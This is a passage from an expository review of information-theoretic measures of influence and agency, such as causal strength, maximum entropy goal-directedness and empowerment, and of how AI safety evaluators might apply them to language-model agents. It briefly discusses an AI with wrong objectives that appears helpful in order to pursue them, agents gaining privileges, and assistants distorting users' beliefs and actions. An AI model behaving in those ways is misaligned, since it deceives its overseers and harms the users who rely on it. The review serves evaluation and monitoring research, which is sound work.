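OP_u(x) = −log₂ [ Σ₊ p(x′)(u(x′) − u_min) / Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u_min) ]

Here p is the default distribution and u_min is the utility of the worst outcome. The upper sum runs over outcomes at least as good as x, and the lower sum runs over all outcomes. Changing the zero point or unit of utility does not affect the result.

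However, an outcome that could never happen can change the score. If an open door has a utility of 1 and a closed door has a utility of 0, the closed door is the worst outcome and adds nothing to either sum. The open door makes up the whole of both, so the robot scores 0 bits for opening it, which is already a problem. Adding an explosion with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero to the list reduces the open door's share to almost exactly 1/16, and the robot then scores 4 bits.

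The review claims the opposite effect, that a sufficiently bad extra outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. By the formula above, such an outcome returns the score to that of the original measure, which ignores magnitudes. Either way, the measure is too fragile to use, because the result depends on which impossible disasters someone lists.

Any other repair either fails one of two conditions or is expected utility itself, with some choice of zero point and unit. The first condition is that an action's score is the average of the scores of its outcomes. The second is that a higher score always means higher expected utility.

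### Expected utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) shows that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the world in a suitable code.

The code comes from a probability model q that favours outcomes with high utility:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes. An efficient code for this model uses −log₂ q(x) bits for outcome x. This equals log₂ Z − u(x), so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by 1 bit. If p is the distribution of outcomes that an action leads to, then

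average description length = log₂ Z − expected utility under p

Since Z doesn't depend on the action, the action with the highest expected utility also gives the shortest average description.

Suppose an open door has a utility of 3 and a closed door has a utility of 0. Then q is 8/9 for open and 1/9 for closed, and the descriptions take 0.17 and 3.17 bits. The average description length is 2.98 bits by default and 0.17 bits when the robot always opens the door, so the robot has shortened the description by 2.81 bits on average.

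This number doesn't measure influence, though, because multiplying every utility by ten increases the reduction to 28.1 bits without changing the preferences. MacDermott's review makes the same criticism, noting that these "bits" are just units of utility.

The description is of the outcome, so its length doesn't depend on how complex the agent is. A robot with the one-line rule "press A" and a robot run by an enormous neural network produce the same 0.17-bit description if both open the door. The description's length is also different from the outcome's Kolmogorov complexity. If somebody strongly prefers one particular screen of random-looking static, that image gets a very short description under their model, although the shortest program that prints it may be a million bits long.

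Wentworth's result is more useful for relating goals to probability distributions. The average description length splits into two parts:

average description length = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, as in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. D(p‖q) is the divergence of the outcomes from the model, and also depends on which outcome occurs. The model exists only if Z is finite. If utility grows by one for every coin somebody owns, and the number of coins is unlimited, Z is infinite.

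### Transfer entropy

If nobody knows what a system is aiming at, we can still look for its influence in recordings of what it did and what happened next. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy for this purpose. For two series of measurements X and Y, it is

T(X→Y) = I(past of X ; next Y | past of Y)

Transfer entropy from X to Y is how many bits the history of X adds to a prediction of Y for someone who already knows the history of Y. It resembles directed information, but it is an average per step, and researchers usually limit the history to a few recent steps.

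Schreiber tests transfer entropy on a sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing rate. Time-delayed mutual information is almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy is larger from heart to breath, which fits the observation that the patient breathes in bursts when the heart rate crosses a threshold. But Schreiber warns that heart rate and breathing rate might both be responding to a common trigger. The calculation can account for a common cause only if the cause is known and has been recorded.

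Transfer entropy can also miss an influence completely. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) describe a counterexample credited to Ay and Polani. Suppose two robots each display a 0 or a 1, and at every step each copies what the other displayed a step earlier. Each robot's display then matches its own from two steps before, so its own history is enough to predict it perfectly. The other robot's history adds nothing, and the transfer entropy is zero. Yet if somebody changes one display by hand, the other changes at the next step. Janzing and colleagues note that directed information has the same problem.

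*Information Flows?* (2015) makes the opposite objection, that transfer entropy credits a single source with effects that don't belong to it alone. Suppose a robot tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to flip a lamp's switch. Learning whether it flipped the switch doesn't help predict the lamp unless we also know whether the lamp was on before. The transfer entropy is 1 bit and is credited entirely to the robot, although that bit comes from the two facts together. This is a good objection if we want to trace where information came from, but 1 bit seems a fair answer if we only want to know whether the robot affects the lamp.

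### Information flow

To separate influence from mere correlation, we can set a variable by hand and see what changes. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare this to putting dye in a river to find out where the water goes. If p(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets X to x, their information flow from X to Y is

I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y|do(x′)) ]

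This is the mutual information we would find if we set X by hand, using each value as often as it normally occurs. A second version also holds some other variables fixed by hand to block their influence.

One of Ay and Polani's examples works as a small electrical circuit. A random signal W, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, sets two switches, X and Y, to the same position. A lamp L lights up only if the switches differ, so it always stays off.

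| Variables | Observed dependence | Information flow |
|---|---|---|
| From switch X to switch Y | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| From signal W to lamp L, given Y | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Switches X and Y always agree, so the position of one reveals the position of the other, but moving X by hand doesn't move Y. The lamp is always off, so the recordings show no connection between it and the signal. However, if somebody holds Y in place, the signal still moves X and therefore controls the lamp.

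Even unlimited recordings may not be enough to calculate the flow. Suppose one lamp copies switch X, while a second lamp copies X when switches X and Y agree but lights up at random when they differ. The switches always agree in normal operation, so both lamps produce identical recordings. With Y held fixed, however, the flow from X to the lamp is 1 bit for the first lamp and 0.31 bits for the second. To tell the lamps apart, someone has to move one switch without the other or inspect the wiring.

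*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) recommends using information flow to establish causal relationships where possible, and transfer entropy only between variables already known to be causally connected. The advice is sensible, but both measures depend on including the other relevant causes, and the paper leaves finding them to future work.

### Causal strength

Information flow can still be zero for a connection that matters. Suppose the signal reaches only switch Y, and X copies Y. If somebody sets X by hand, the lamp lights half the time in either position, because Y is still random. If somebody fixes Y, then X is fixed too and has no variation to pass on. Both versions of information flow from X to the lamp are therefore zero, even though the wire from X to the lamp keeps the lamp off.

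Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of this connection by imagining that somebody cuts the wire. The loose end at the lamp then receives random values, each as often as X normally takes it, but unrelated to anything else in the circuit. The causal strength is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the normal behaviour and the behaviour after the cut:

C(X→L) = Σ p(x,y,l) log₂ [ p(l|x,y) / Σ p(x′) p(l|x′,y) ]

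In normal operation, the lamp is always off. After the cut, it is off only half the time, so the strength is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit.

The calculation requires a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, with no hidden common causes. It also requires the probabilities of the lamp's responses to combinations of switch positions that never occur in normal operation. Janzing and colleagues point out that nobody can learn these probabilities from observation alone, even with the correct diagram.

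The causal strength is zero for the robot that always presses A. If somebody cut its connection to the panel and fed the panel actions drawn at random from the robot's usual ones, the panel would still receive A every time. In a vaccine example from Janzing and colleagues, cutting the connection means giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random. If everybody gets the vaccine, this changes nothing, so the causal strength is zero however many infections the vaccine prevents.

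The average causal effect avoids this problem. It is the difference between an outcome's probabilities under two settings of the cause. Pressing A instead of D raises the probability of an open door from 1/16 to 1, an effect of 15/16. But someone has to choose D as the alternative, which brings back the problem of the default. The average causal effect also shows no influence of switch X on the lamp, because the lamp lights half the time whichever way somebody sets X.

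Influence may also depend on the situation. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calculates the mutual information between an agent's action and an object's next state separately for each starting state. For a robot arm that moves at random, the mutual information would be zero while a cup is out of reach and positive once the arm can touch it. If the agent's choice of actions doesn't depend on the state, averaging the mutual information over states gives Janzing and colleagues' causal strength.

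A system can have a strong causal connection to an outcome while only passing on influence that began elsewhere. Suppose an operator tosses a coin and sends the result to a robot, which opens the door on heads and leaves it closed on tails. Without the caretaker, the causal strength from robot to door is 1 bit, but the robot only passes on the result of the toss. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proposes a measure that separates inherited influence from influence that arises in the system itself, which causal strength doesn't do. In that framework, what arises in a variable is whatever its causes don't determine. A robot that ignored the operator and tossed its own coin would therefore get the full bit. A deterministic robot would get nothing, even if it worked out from the operator's messages when people needed the door.

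## What separates an agent from a mere cause?

A landslide can bury a village, but it isn't an agent, because it has no goal. A measure of causal strength can't distinguish the landslide from a demolition crew that flattens the village on purpose. Optimisation power can't either, because it depends only on how improbable the result was and how somebody ranks it, and a rare landslide may produce the outcome a property developer wanted.

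Many of the formal tests for agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and called this the intentional stance. In the alternative, the physical stance, we predict a system's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics.

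### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between these two stances into a calculation. They explain the same behaviour in two ways. A device explanation is a function that takes everything the system has received and done so far and gives the probabilities of its next output. An agent explanation is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal and sometimes makes mistakes. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the start, then

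P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed outputs under the agent explanations, and M_d is their probability under the device explanations. Each is a weighted average over many explanations. In the most general version, an explanation of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), as in Solomonoff induction.

Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more simply than the goal of reaching the ground does, because the goal doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "heat when it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally long. The Go-playing network in AlphaGo is easier to explain as an agent, because the goal of winning at Go is short, while a mechanical description of the network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

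Here, unlike earlier, description length measures the two explanations of a system's behaviour. Neither length shows how far the system's influence reaches. If somebody connected a thermostat to a power station instead of a radiator, both explanations would stay about the same length.

Orseau and colleagues tested a simplified version on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four balloons, which were the possible goals. The device explanations could predict its moves only from its last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, they favoured an agent by almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy route was good evidence of a goal. When the triangle ran in circles or followed walls, the odds favoured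 a device. Random moves also got a 92% probability of being a device, although neither kind of explanation predicted them well, because the two probabilities must sum to 1.

The result also depends on which kinds of agent the calculation allows. One triangle headed for a balloon and then changed course towards another balloon. The device explanations predicted this path better than explanations that treated the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal, but explanations that let the agent occasionally switch goals predicted it far better than either.

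The general version has a deeper problem, because a device can be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. If the planner takes c bits, every agent explanation has a copy among the device explanations that is only c bits longer. M_d is therefore at least 2^(−c) times M_g, and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would give these copies less weight. But the penalty wouldn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising long goals more heavily, for example by counting each goal's length twice, but they don't derive how large this penalty should be.

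### Would it act differently if the world worked differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that we can mistake an accident for a goal if we test a system by what it actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

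In one example, a mouse stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese 70% of the time, and one that chooses left finds it 30% of the time. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If the mouse starts choosing left, its policy depends on where its actions lead. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, and see whether it learns to aim away from the cheese.

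Kenton and colleagues treat the location of the cheese, the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's decision rule as variables in a causal model. Their algorithm uses experiments on such variables to identify which are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for AI systems under the name "functional agency" and notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study humans do.

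A landslide fails this test, since moving the village doesn't change the landslide's course. A thermostat also fails, because if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, it keeps switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they regard the process that trains an AI policy as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because it no longer adapts after training.

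If a language model with fixed parameters reads a message that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may choose a different command. Its policy as a function of everything it has read stays the same, but its behaviour changes in the way the test requires of an agent. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether we treat the message as part of the experiment or as another input.

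*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection. The algorithm requires somebody to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". The same situation can be modelled with or without these labels, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the model that has them. The algorithm also gives a yes-or-no answer, which seems too crude for borderline cases.

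### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the number of bits by which a goal improves predictions of a system's actions compared with random guessing. Suppose the mouse can now see the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side. To predict the mouse's behaviour from the goal of getting the cheese, we also have to decide how competent it is. For each level of success, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the mouse. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action d in situation s with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β represents competence. If n is the number of actions and π_β(d|s) is the predicted probability, then

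MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ π_β(d|s) − log₂(1/n)]

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and MEG is 0.28 bits. If it always goes towards the cheese, MEG is 1 bit. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero, and so does any system with respect to something it can't affect. Multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't change the score, because a smaller β gives the same predictions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because always avoiding it is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

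If we don't know a system's goal, we can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. One theorem limits how far ahead we have to search. If a system can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on an agent that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. For the best policy, MEG with respect to the true reward fell from 37.8 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) with one goal square to 16.8 with three, because more policies did well on the easier task. It rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The search for an unknown goal gave values that stayed between 32 and 36 nats. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. With one square,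 the search gave a lower value than MEG for the true reward, which can happen because the search only finds a lower bound.

MEG depends heavily on which variables the goals may refer to. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goals may refer to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. The score may be misleadingly low if we leave out the variable that the system is steering.

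Excluding actions doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the four-button robot is jammed and always presses D, which does nothing. The goal of leaving the room unchanged predicts this perfectly, so the robot gets the maximum score of 2 bits. We can expose the fault by swapping the wires of C and D at random each day and letting the robot see the wiring. The jammed robot now turns on the light on half of all days. The goal that fits best is "don't open the door", which predicts C and D equally, so the score falls to 1 bit. A robot that always finds the button that does nothing would still score 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues leave measuring MEG under such interventions to future work. Doing so would combine their graded score with the experiments in *Discovering Agents*, and seems the most promising way to fix the weaknesses of both.

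### Performance compared with the length of the goal

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy takes another approach to the problem of contrived goals, by making long goals count against the explanation. Her measure can be written as

score = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well on U) − K(U)

where K(U) is the description length of the goal U. The first term resembles optimisation power, except that it compares the system's policy with other policies.

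Suppose a door opens only after the right sequence of ten presses on four buttons. A robot that presses at random has a 1 in 4^10 chance of opening it, which corresponds to 20 bits. If the goal "open the door" takes 8 bits to describe, a robot that opens the door scores 20 − 8 = 12 bits. We could also explain its behaviour by the goal "press exactly this sequence", but if the sequence is patternless, that goal takes about 20 bits to describe, so the score is about zero.

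The score depends on what "a random policy" means. If the policy presses each of the four buttons with equal probability, a robot jammed on D also scores well. Such a policy would press D ten times in a row only once in 4^10 tries, and the goal "always press D" has a short description. After a million presses, the improbability is 2 million bits, while the description is still short. To avoid this, the random policy has to favour short programs. "Always press D" is then a likely policy, so the jammed robot no longer scores well.

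But favouring short programs brings back the problem with devices. A program that tries every possible plan for U is about K(U) + c bits long, where c covers the planner and a description of the world. It does at least as well as any other policy, so the improbability is at most about K(U) + c bits and the score is at most about c. Kosoy has also proposed a complexity measure that includes length, running time and memory. Under this measure, a planner that tries everything is very complex, so a system can score highly if every program that performs as well is long or slow compared with the goal.

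Kosoy uses the measure in PreDCA, a proposed protocol for an AI that would infer what people want and help them get it. A commenter on the post *PreDCA* asks how a real computer could use the measure when nobody can compute K, and the reply is that the AI would make increasingly informed guesses. Another commenter raises a more serious problem. If two goals fit a person's behaviour about equally well, the measure favours the one with the shorter description. The AI could therefore infer a simple goal of making people feel happy instead of a more complicated one that rules out keeping their brains in vats, even if the second is what the person wants.

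The same behaviour can also fit two goals when one serves the other. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an AI with the wrong objectives may seem helpful because being helpful is useful for pursuing them. More data of the same kind won't necessarily tell us which explanation is right.

### Lookup tables and the agent structure problem

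A system might also behave like an agent without anything inside it that resembles planning. The *agent structure problem* concerns the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant asked a version of this question in 2019, and Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to make the conjecture precise enough to prove.

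The standard counterexample is a lookup table, which can copy any agent exactly by listing what to do after every possible history. But suppose the four-button robot receives one of two signals at each step. After 30 steps, there are about a billion possible signal sequences, and a table with 2 bits for each takes up about 2 billion bits. Ten more steps make the table about a thousand times larger, while a program that computes what to do may need only a few thousand bits in either case. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even the most efficient code for the individual entries only slows this growth.

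The relevant length here is that of the program actually running. K is the same for the table and the compact program, because it depends only on their behaviour. If a system behaves well in far more situations than its program could list, it isn't just looking up the answers. A language model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion prompts of three tokens, so the model can't contain a separate entry for each. But it could easily store the answers to a test of a thousand questions.

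Good behaviour and a short program are therefore evidence of some inner structure, but that structure may not be an agent's. A robot can escape many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, a very short rule that uses no map, plan or representation of the exit. To rule out such shortcuts, the system would also have to do well on tasks that no single simple rule can solve, such as reaching any point in the maze that someone names. Even the theorems about competence at many goals show only that a policy contains information about the world, not how the system uses it.

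*Behavior versus structure* explains why the distinction matters. A system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas a system with an agent's structure would keep pursuing its goal in new situations. The conjecture is still informal. Altair hopes to turn it into counting arguments, and compares a successful theorem to Shannon's derivation of his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms.

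### Does agency depend on the observer?

All these tests require someone to make a choice first, for example of the possible goals, the variables or the programming language. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such a choice is unavoidable. They start from four conditions for agency. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal.

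Whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice we make. If a person uses a stick to feel their way, we can draw the system's boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test. We can attribute a goal to anything, even by saying that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C has the goal of giving that setting. A goal that values every outcome equally is compatible with any behaviour. Finally, a policy that turns left at red lights and right at green ones adapts to the lights, but we can also describe it as one fixed rule.

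Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency depends on which frame is used. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to future work.

The best reply is that agency depends on a frame, but the choice of frame isn't arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference and is still a useful quantity. *The Veto Variable* makes part of this reply, arguing that a formal measure of goal-directedness makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. We can also compare frames by how well they predict. Attributing a goal to the rock adds nothing to the predictions of physics, but knowing that a chess program is trying to win helps us predict how a game will end even if we can't predict its moves. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible way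 to choose between frames.

This reply rules out the rock, but it doesn't make agency independent of the observer. Someone with unlimited computing power could predict the chess program from its code and would gain nothing from thinking about its goals. A good prediction also doesn't identify the system's true goal. *The Veto Variable* concedes that it shows only that the behaviour is close to what some goal would call for.

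### Does empowerment track agency?

Empowerment doesn't measure agency, because it describes a position that anything could occupy. A random number generator operating the controls of a dam has the same empowerment as an engineer with the same controls. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result about influence in a given state. If an object's next state depends on the actions of one agent that tries every action with some probability, it also depends on the actions of any other agent that does so. Whether there is any influence therefore depends on the situation, and an agent that chooses its actions by tossing a coin can have influence just as a skilled agent can.

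The table compares three robots at the panel with four buttons. MEG is measured with respect to what happens in the room. In the last two columns, somebody swaps the wires of C and D at random each day and lets the robot see the wiring.

| Robot | Empowerment | MEG, fixed wiring | MEG, changing wiring | Adapts to the wiring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns on the light | 1.58 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | Yes |
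| Jammed on D | 1.58 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | No |
| Presses at random | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |

If a system has no empowerment over some part of the world, its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with respect to that part must be zero. This limits the evidence its behaviour can provide, but the system may still have goals. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency because the body can't carry out the actions it intends. A completely paralysed person may have almost no empowerment over the room and still know what they would do if they could move.

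## Can safety evaluators use these measures on AI agents?

Evaluators can already use some of these measures to compare AI agents or to find moments in a log worth examining. They can't yet use the measures to show that an agent's influence is small, unless the agent has very few ways to act. The agents here are language models that repeatedly read text about their situation and reply with an action, such as clicking a link or running a command.

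### Estimating empowerment from text

Counting outcomes works as a way to calculate empowerment for a robot with four buttons. It is harder for an agent that browses the web, because the agent may never read exactly the same page twice, and two differently worded pages may describe the same situation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) proposes a method, EELMA, that avoids counting.

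EELMA starts from logs of what an agent read and did. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A small network then shortens each vector to 32 numbers.

Next, EELMA picks a moment in a log and a later moment in the same log, a random number of steps ahead. It trains two more networks on a matching task. They receive the first observation and 256 possible later ones, of which one is real and the others come from elsewhere in the data, and they have to give the real one the highest score. They do this once with only the first observation and once with the agent's action as well. If the action makes the real future easier to identify, the two share information. The estimate is

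average of [score with the action − score without the action]

which approximates the mutual information between an action and a later state, given the current state.

Song and colleagues call this quantity effective empowerment. It counts only the choices the agent actually makes, so it isn't a channel capacity, which assumes the best possible way of choosing actions.

The agents in the experiments had many different goals, which the estimator doesn't use as input. A competent agent therefore takes different actions from the same state and ends up in different places, which raises its score. An agent that pursued a single goal and took the same route to a company's payroll system every time would score close to zero.

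The measure can also count correlation as influence. Suppose an agent scrolls up whenever it is about to visit one site and down whenever it is about to visit another. The scrolling changes nothing, but it predicts where the agent will go, so it counts as 1 bit. In Song and colleagues' simple games, moves that changed nothing scored much lower than moves that did, so the problem was probably small there.

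### How accurate are the estimates?

Song and colleagues checked the estimates by counting in two games small enough to allow it. In one, an agent moves around a 5×5 grid containing boxes. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's rankings of the states in each game were close to those from counting, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In the grid, an agent confined to two squares scored low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could move the boxes scored highest.

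The researchers then had a language model reword the observations. After rewording, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, while EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13. But an appendix reports a much worse result for EELMA in the puzzle. The true average there was 0.295 bits, and EELMA's average fell from 0.223 to 0.025 after rewording. An estimate that is 0.27 bits too low on average can't have a typical error of 0.13 bits unless the two results weight the states differently, so it is unclear how accurate EELMA is when the wording varies.

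The estimates can also be too high. Each of the two matching tasks gives a lower bound on mutual information, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound. In the same appendix, the average estimate for the grid was 0.149 bits, above the true value of 0.134.

Song and colleagues also calculated the true capacity for these games with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. When they added boxes or disks, the agents used a smaller share of the available capacity and earned less reward. This comparison separates what the position allows from what the agent does. Evaluators would like to make that distinction, but nobody can calculate the capacity of the open web in this way.

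### Does effective empowerment track capability?

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a stand-in for general capability. Some theory supports this. If all reward functions are equally likely, and the agent favours actions that bring more reward, then high effective empowerment guarantees at least a certain average reward. But an agent can earn high average reward without high effective empowerment, so a low score doesn't rule out a capable agent.

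In the two games, agents with higher scores generally earned more reward. The researchers then tested four models on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic tasks on copies of websites. Scores and rewards were strongly correlated on three of the four kinds of site but unrelated on the fourth, a shop, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation was only 0.39, which could easily arise by chance with so few data points.

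The reward in these comparisons is smaller for slow successes. This matters for safety because an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can do something dangerous won't care much about a few extra steps. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 17% of the time and GPT-4o 14%, but o3 took about 20 steps per success and GPT-4o about 14. GPT-4o scored 0.71 bits and o3 only 0.39, slightly less than GPT-4o-mini, which succeeded 5% of the time.

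A second benchmark, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents that use software tools. On its airline tasks, larger models had higher empowerment scores and earned more reward. On its retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment scores. They made up many different invalid commands and got different error messages back, which EELMA counted as influence. Effective empowerment still did better than measuring how many different states an agent visited, a measure that favoured the less capable models.

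### Spotting moments of high influence

EELMA can also score individual actions. Song and colleagues changed the administration pages of WebArena's shop so that the agent first had to find a username and password on another page and log in. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure also indicates roughly how large the estimation errors are. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, since only 22 username entries were invalid.

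Song and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use such scores to notice when an agent gains privileges, without listing every dangerous action in advance. That would be valuable, but the test compares successful logins only with failed ones. It doesn't show how many ordinary clicks score as high, so a monitor's false alarm rate is unknown. The agents' standard instructions also gave the address of the page with the passwords, so logging in was part of the assigned task. The researchers accept that high empowerment doesn't imply power-seeking. For now, EELMA is best suited to choosing which moments in a long log a person should read first.

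### How much do users' goals still show in the outcome?

Evaluators can also measure how much influence an AI system leaves to its users. Goal revelation does part of this, but the floor under it that comes from individual power depends on how people would pursue goals they don't have, which no log records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor, the satisfaction floor, from two averages. P is the share of interactions that satisfy the goal the user was pursuing. K is the average number of goals, out of a list of N, that an interaction satisfies, whether or not anyone intended it. If q = K/N, then

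goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Here q is the chance that an interaction satisfies a goal picked at random from the list. The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between success at the user's goal and success at a random one. The proof reduces each interaction to a single bit, whether it satisfied the goal, and discarding the other details can't add information.

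Suppose an office assistant handles eight equally common requests. It satisfies the user's request 80% of the time, and each interaction satisfies 1.6 of the eight goals on average. Then q is 0.2, and the floor is 0.8 log₂ 4 + 0.2 log₂ ¼ = 1.2 bits, out of a possible 3. The table compares it with three other assistants.

| Assistant | P | K | Floor in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually does what the user wants | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
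| Does what the user wants half the time | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Never does what the user wants | 0 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Does most things on the list, whatever the user wants | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0 |

The last assistant has the same success rate as the first, but its users' wishes make no detectable difference. The second and third have the same floor because consistently avoiding a goal also reveals it. An operator therefore has to report both the floor and whether P is above or below q.

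The calculation needs a list of possible goals and three labels for each interaction: where it starts and ends, which goals its outcome satisfied, and which goal the user was pursuing. Software can check outcomes automatically if the goals are precise enough, such as "the file is saved before the meeting". The user's own goal is harder to label, because somebody has to ask the user or guess. The formula also assumes all goals are equally common, so an operator would have to reweight most real logs.

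With good labels, an operator could use the floor to check whether outcomes still depend on what users want. A fall in the floor is only a warning, since the true value may not have changed. The floor also doesn't account for how users came to have their goals. If an assistant persuades a user to adopt a new goal and then helps them achieve it, the log records a success.

### Looking for disempowerment in conversations

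Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, look for influence of this kind in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is quite different from channel capacity. A prisoner has little empowerment in the information-theoretic sense, but isn't disempowered in the paper's sense if they understand their situation and act on their own values.

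The researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly rate the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filters out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rates the potential for each of the three kinds of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In one pattern, people asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, apparently sent its messages word for word, and came back for more.

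Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people never notice the distortion or don't return to the chat to mention it.

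More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This test is lenient, because a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

Unlike EELMA, this method counts conversations instead of measuring bits, and it doesn't estimate what users would have believed or done without Claude. It also finds only patterns defined in advance. But it can detect influence on people's beliefs and decisions, which Song and colleagues say their measure doesn't capture. Evaluators can use it to measure how often conversations show known signs of harmful influence, and whether some subjects carry more risk than others.

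Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. An operator who used approval ratings as labels for the satisfaction floor might therefore count some of these conversations as successes.

### What evaluators measure now

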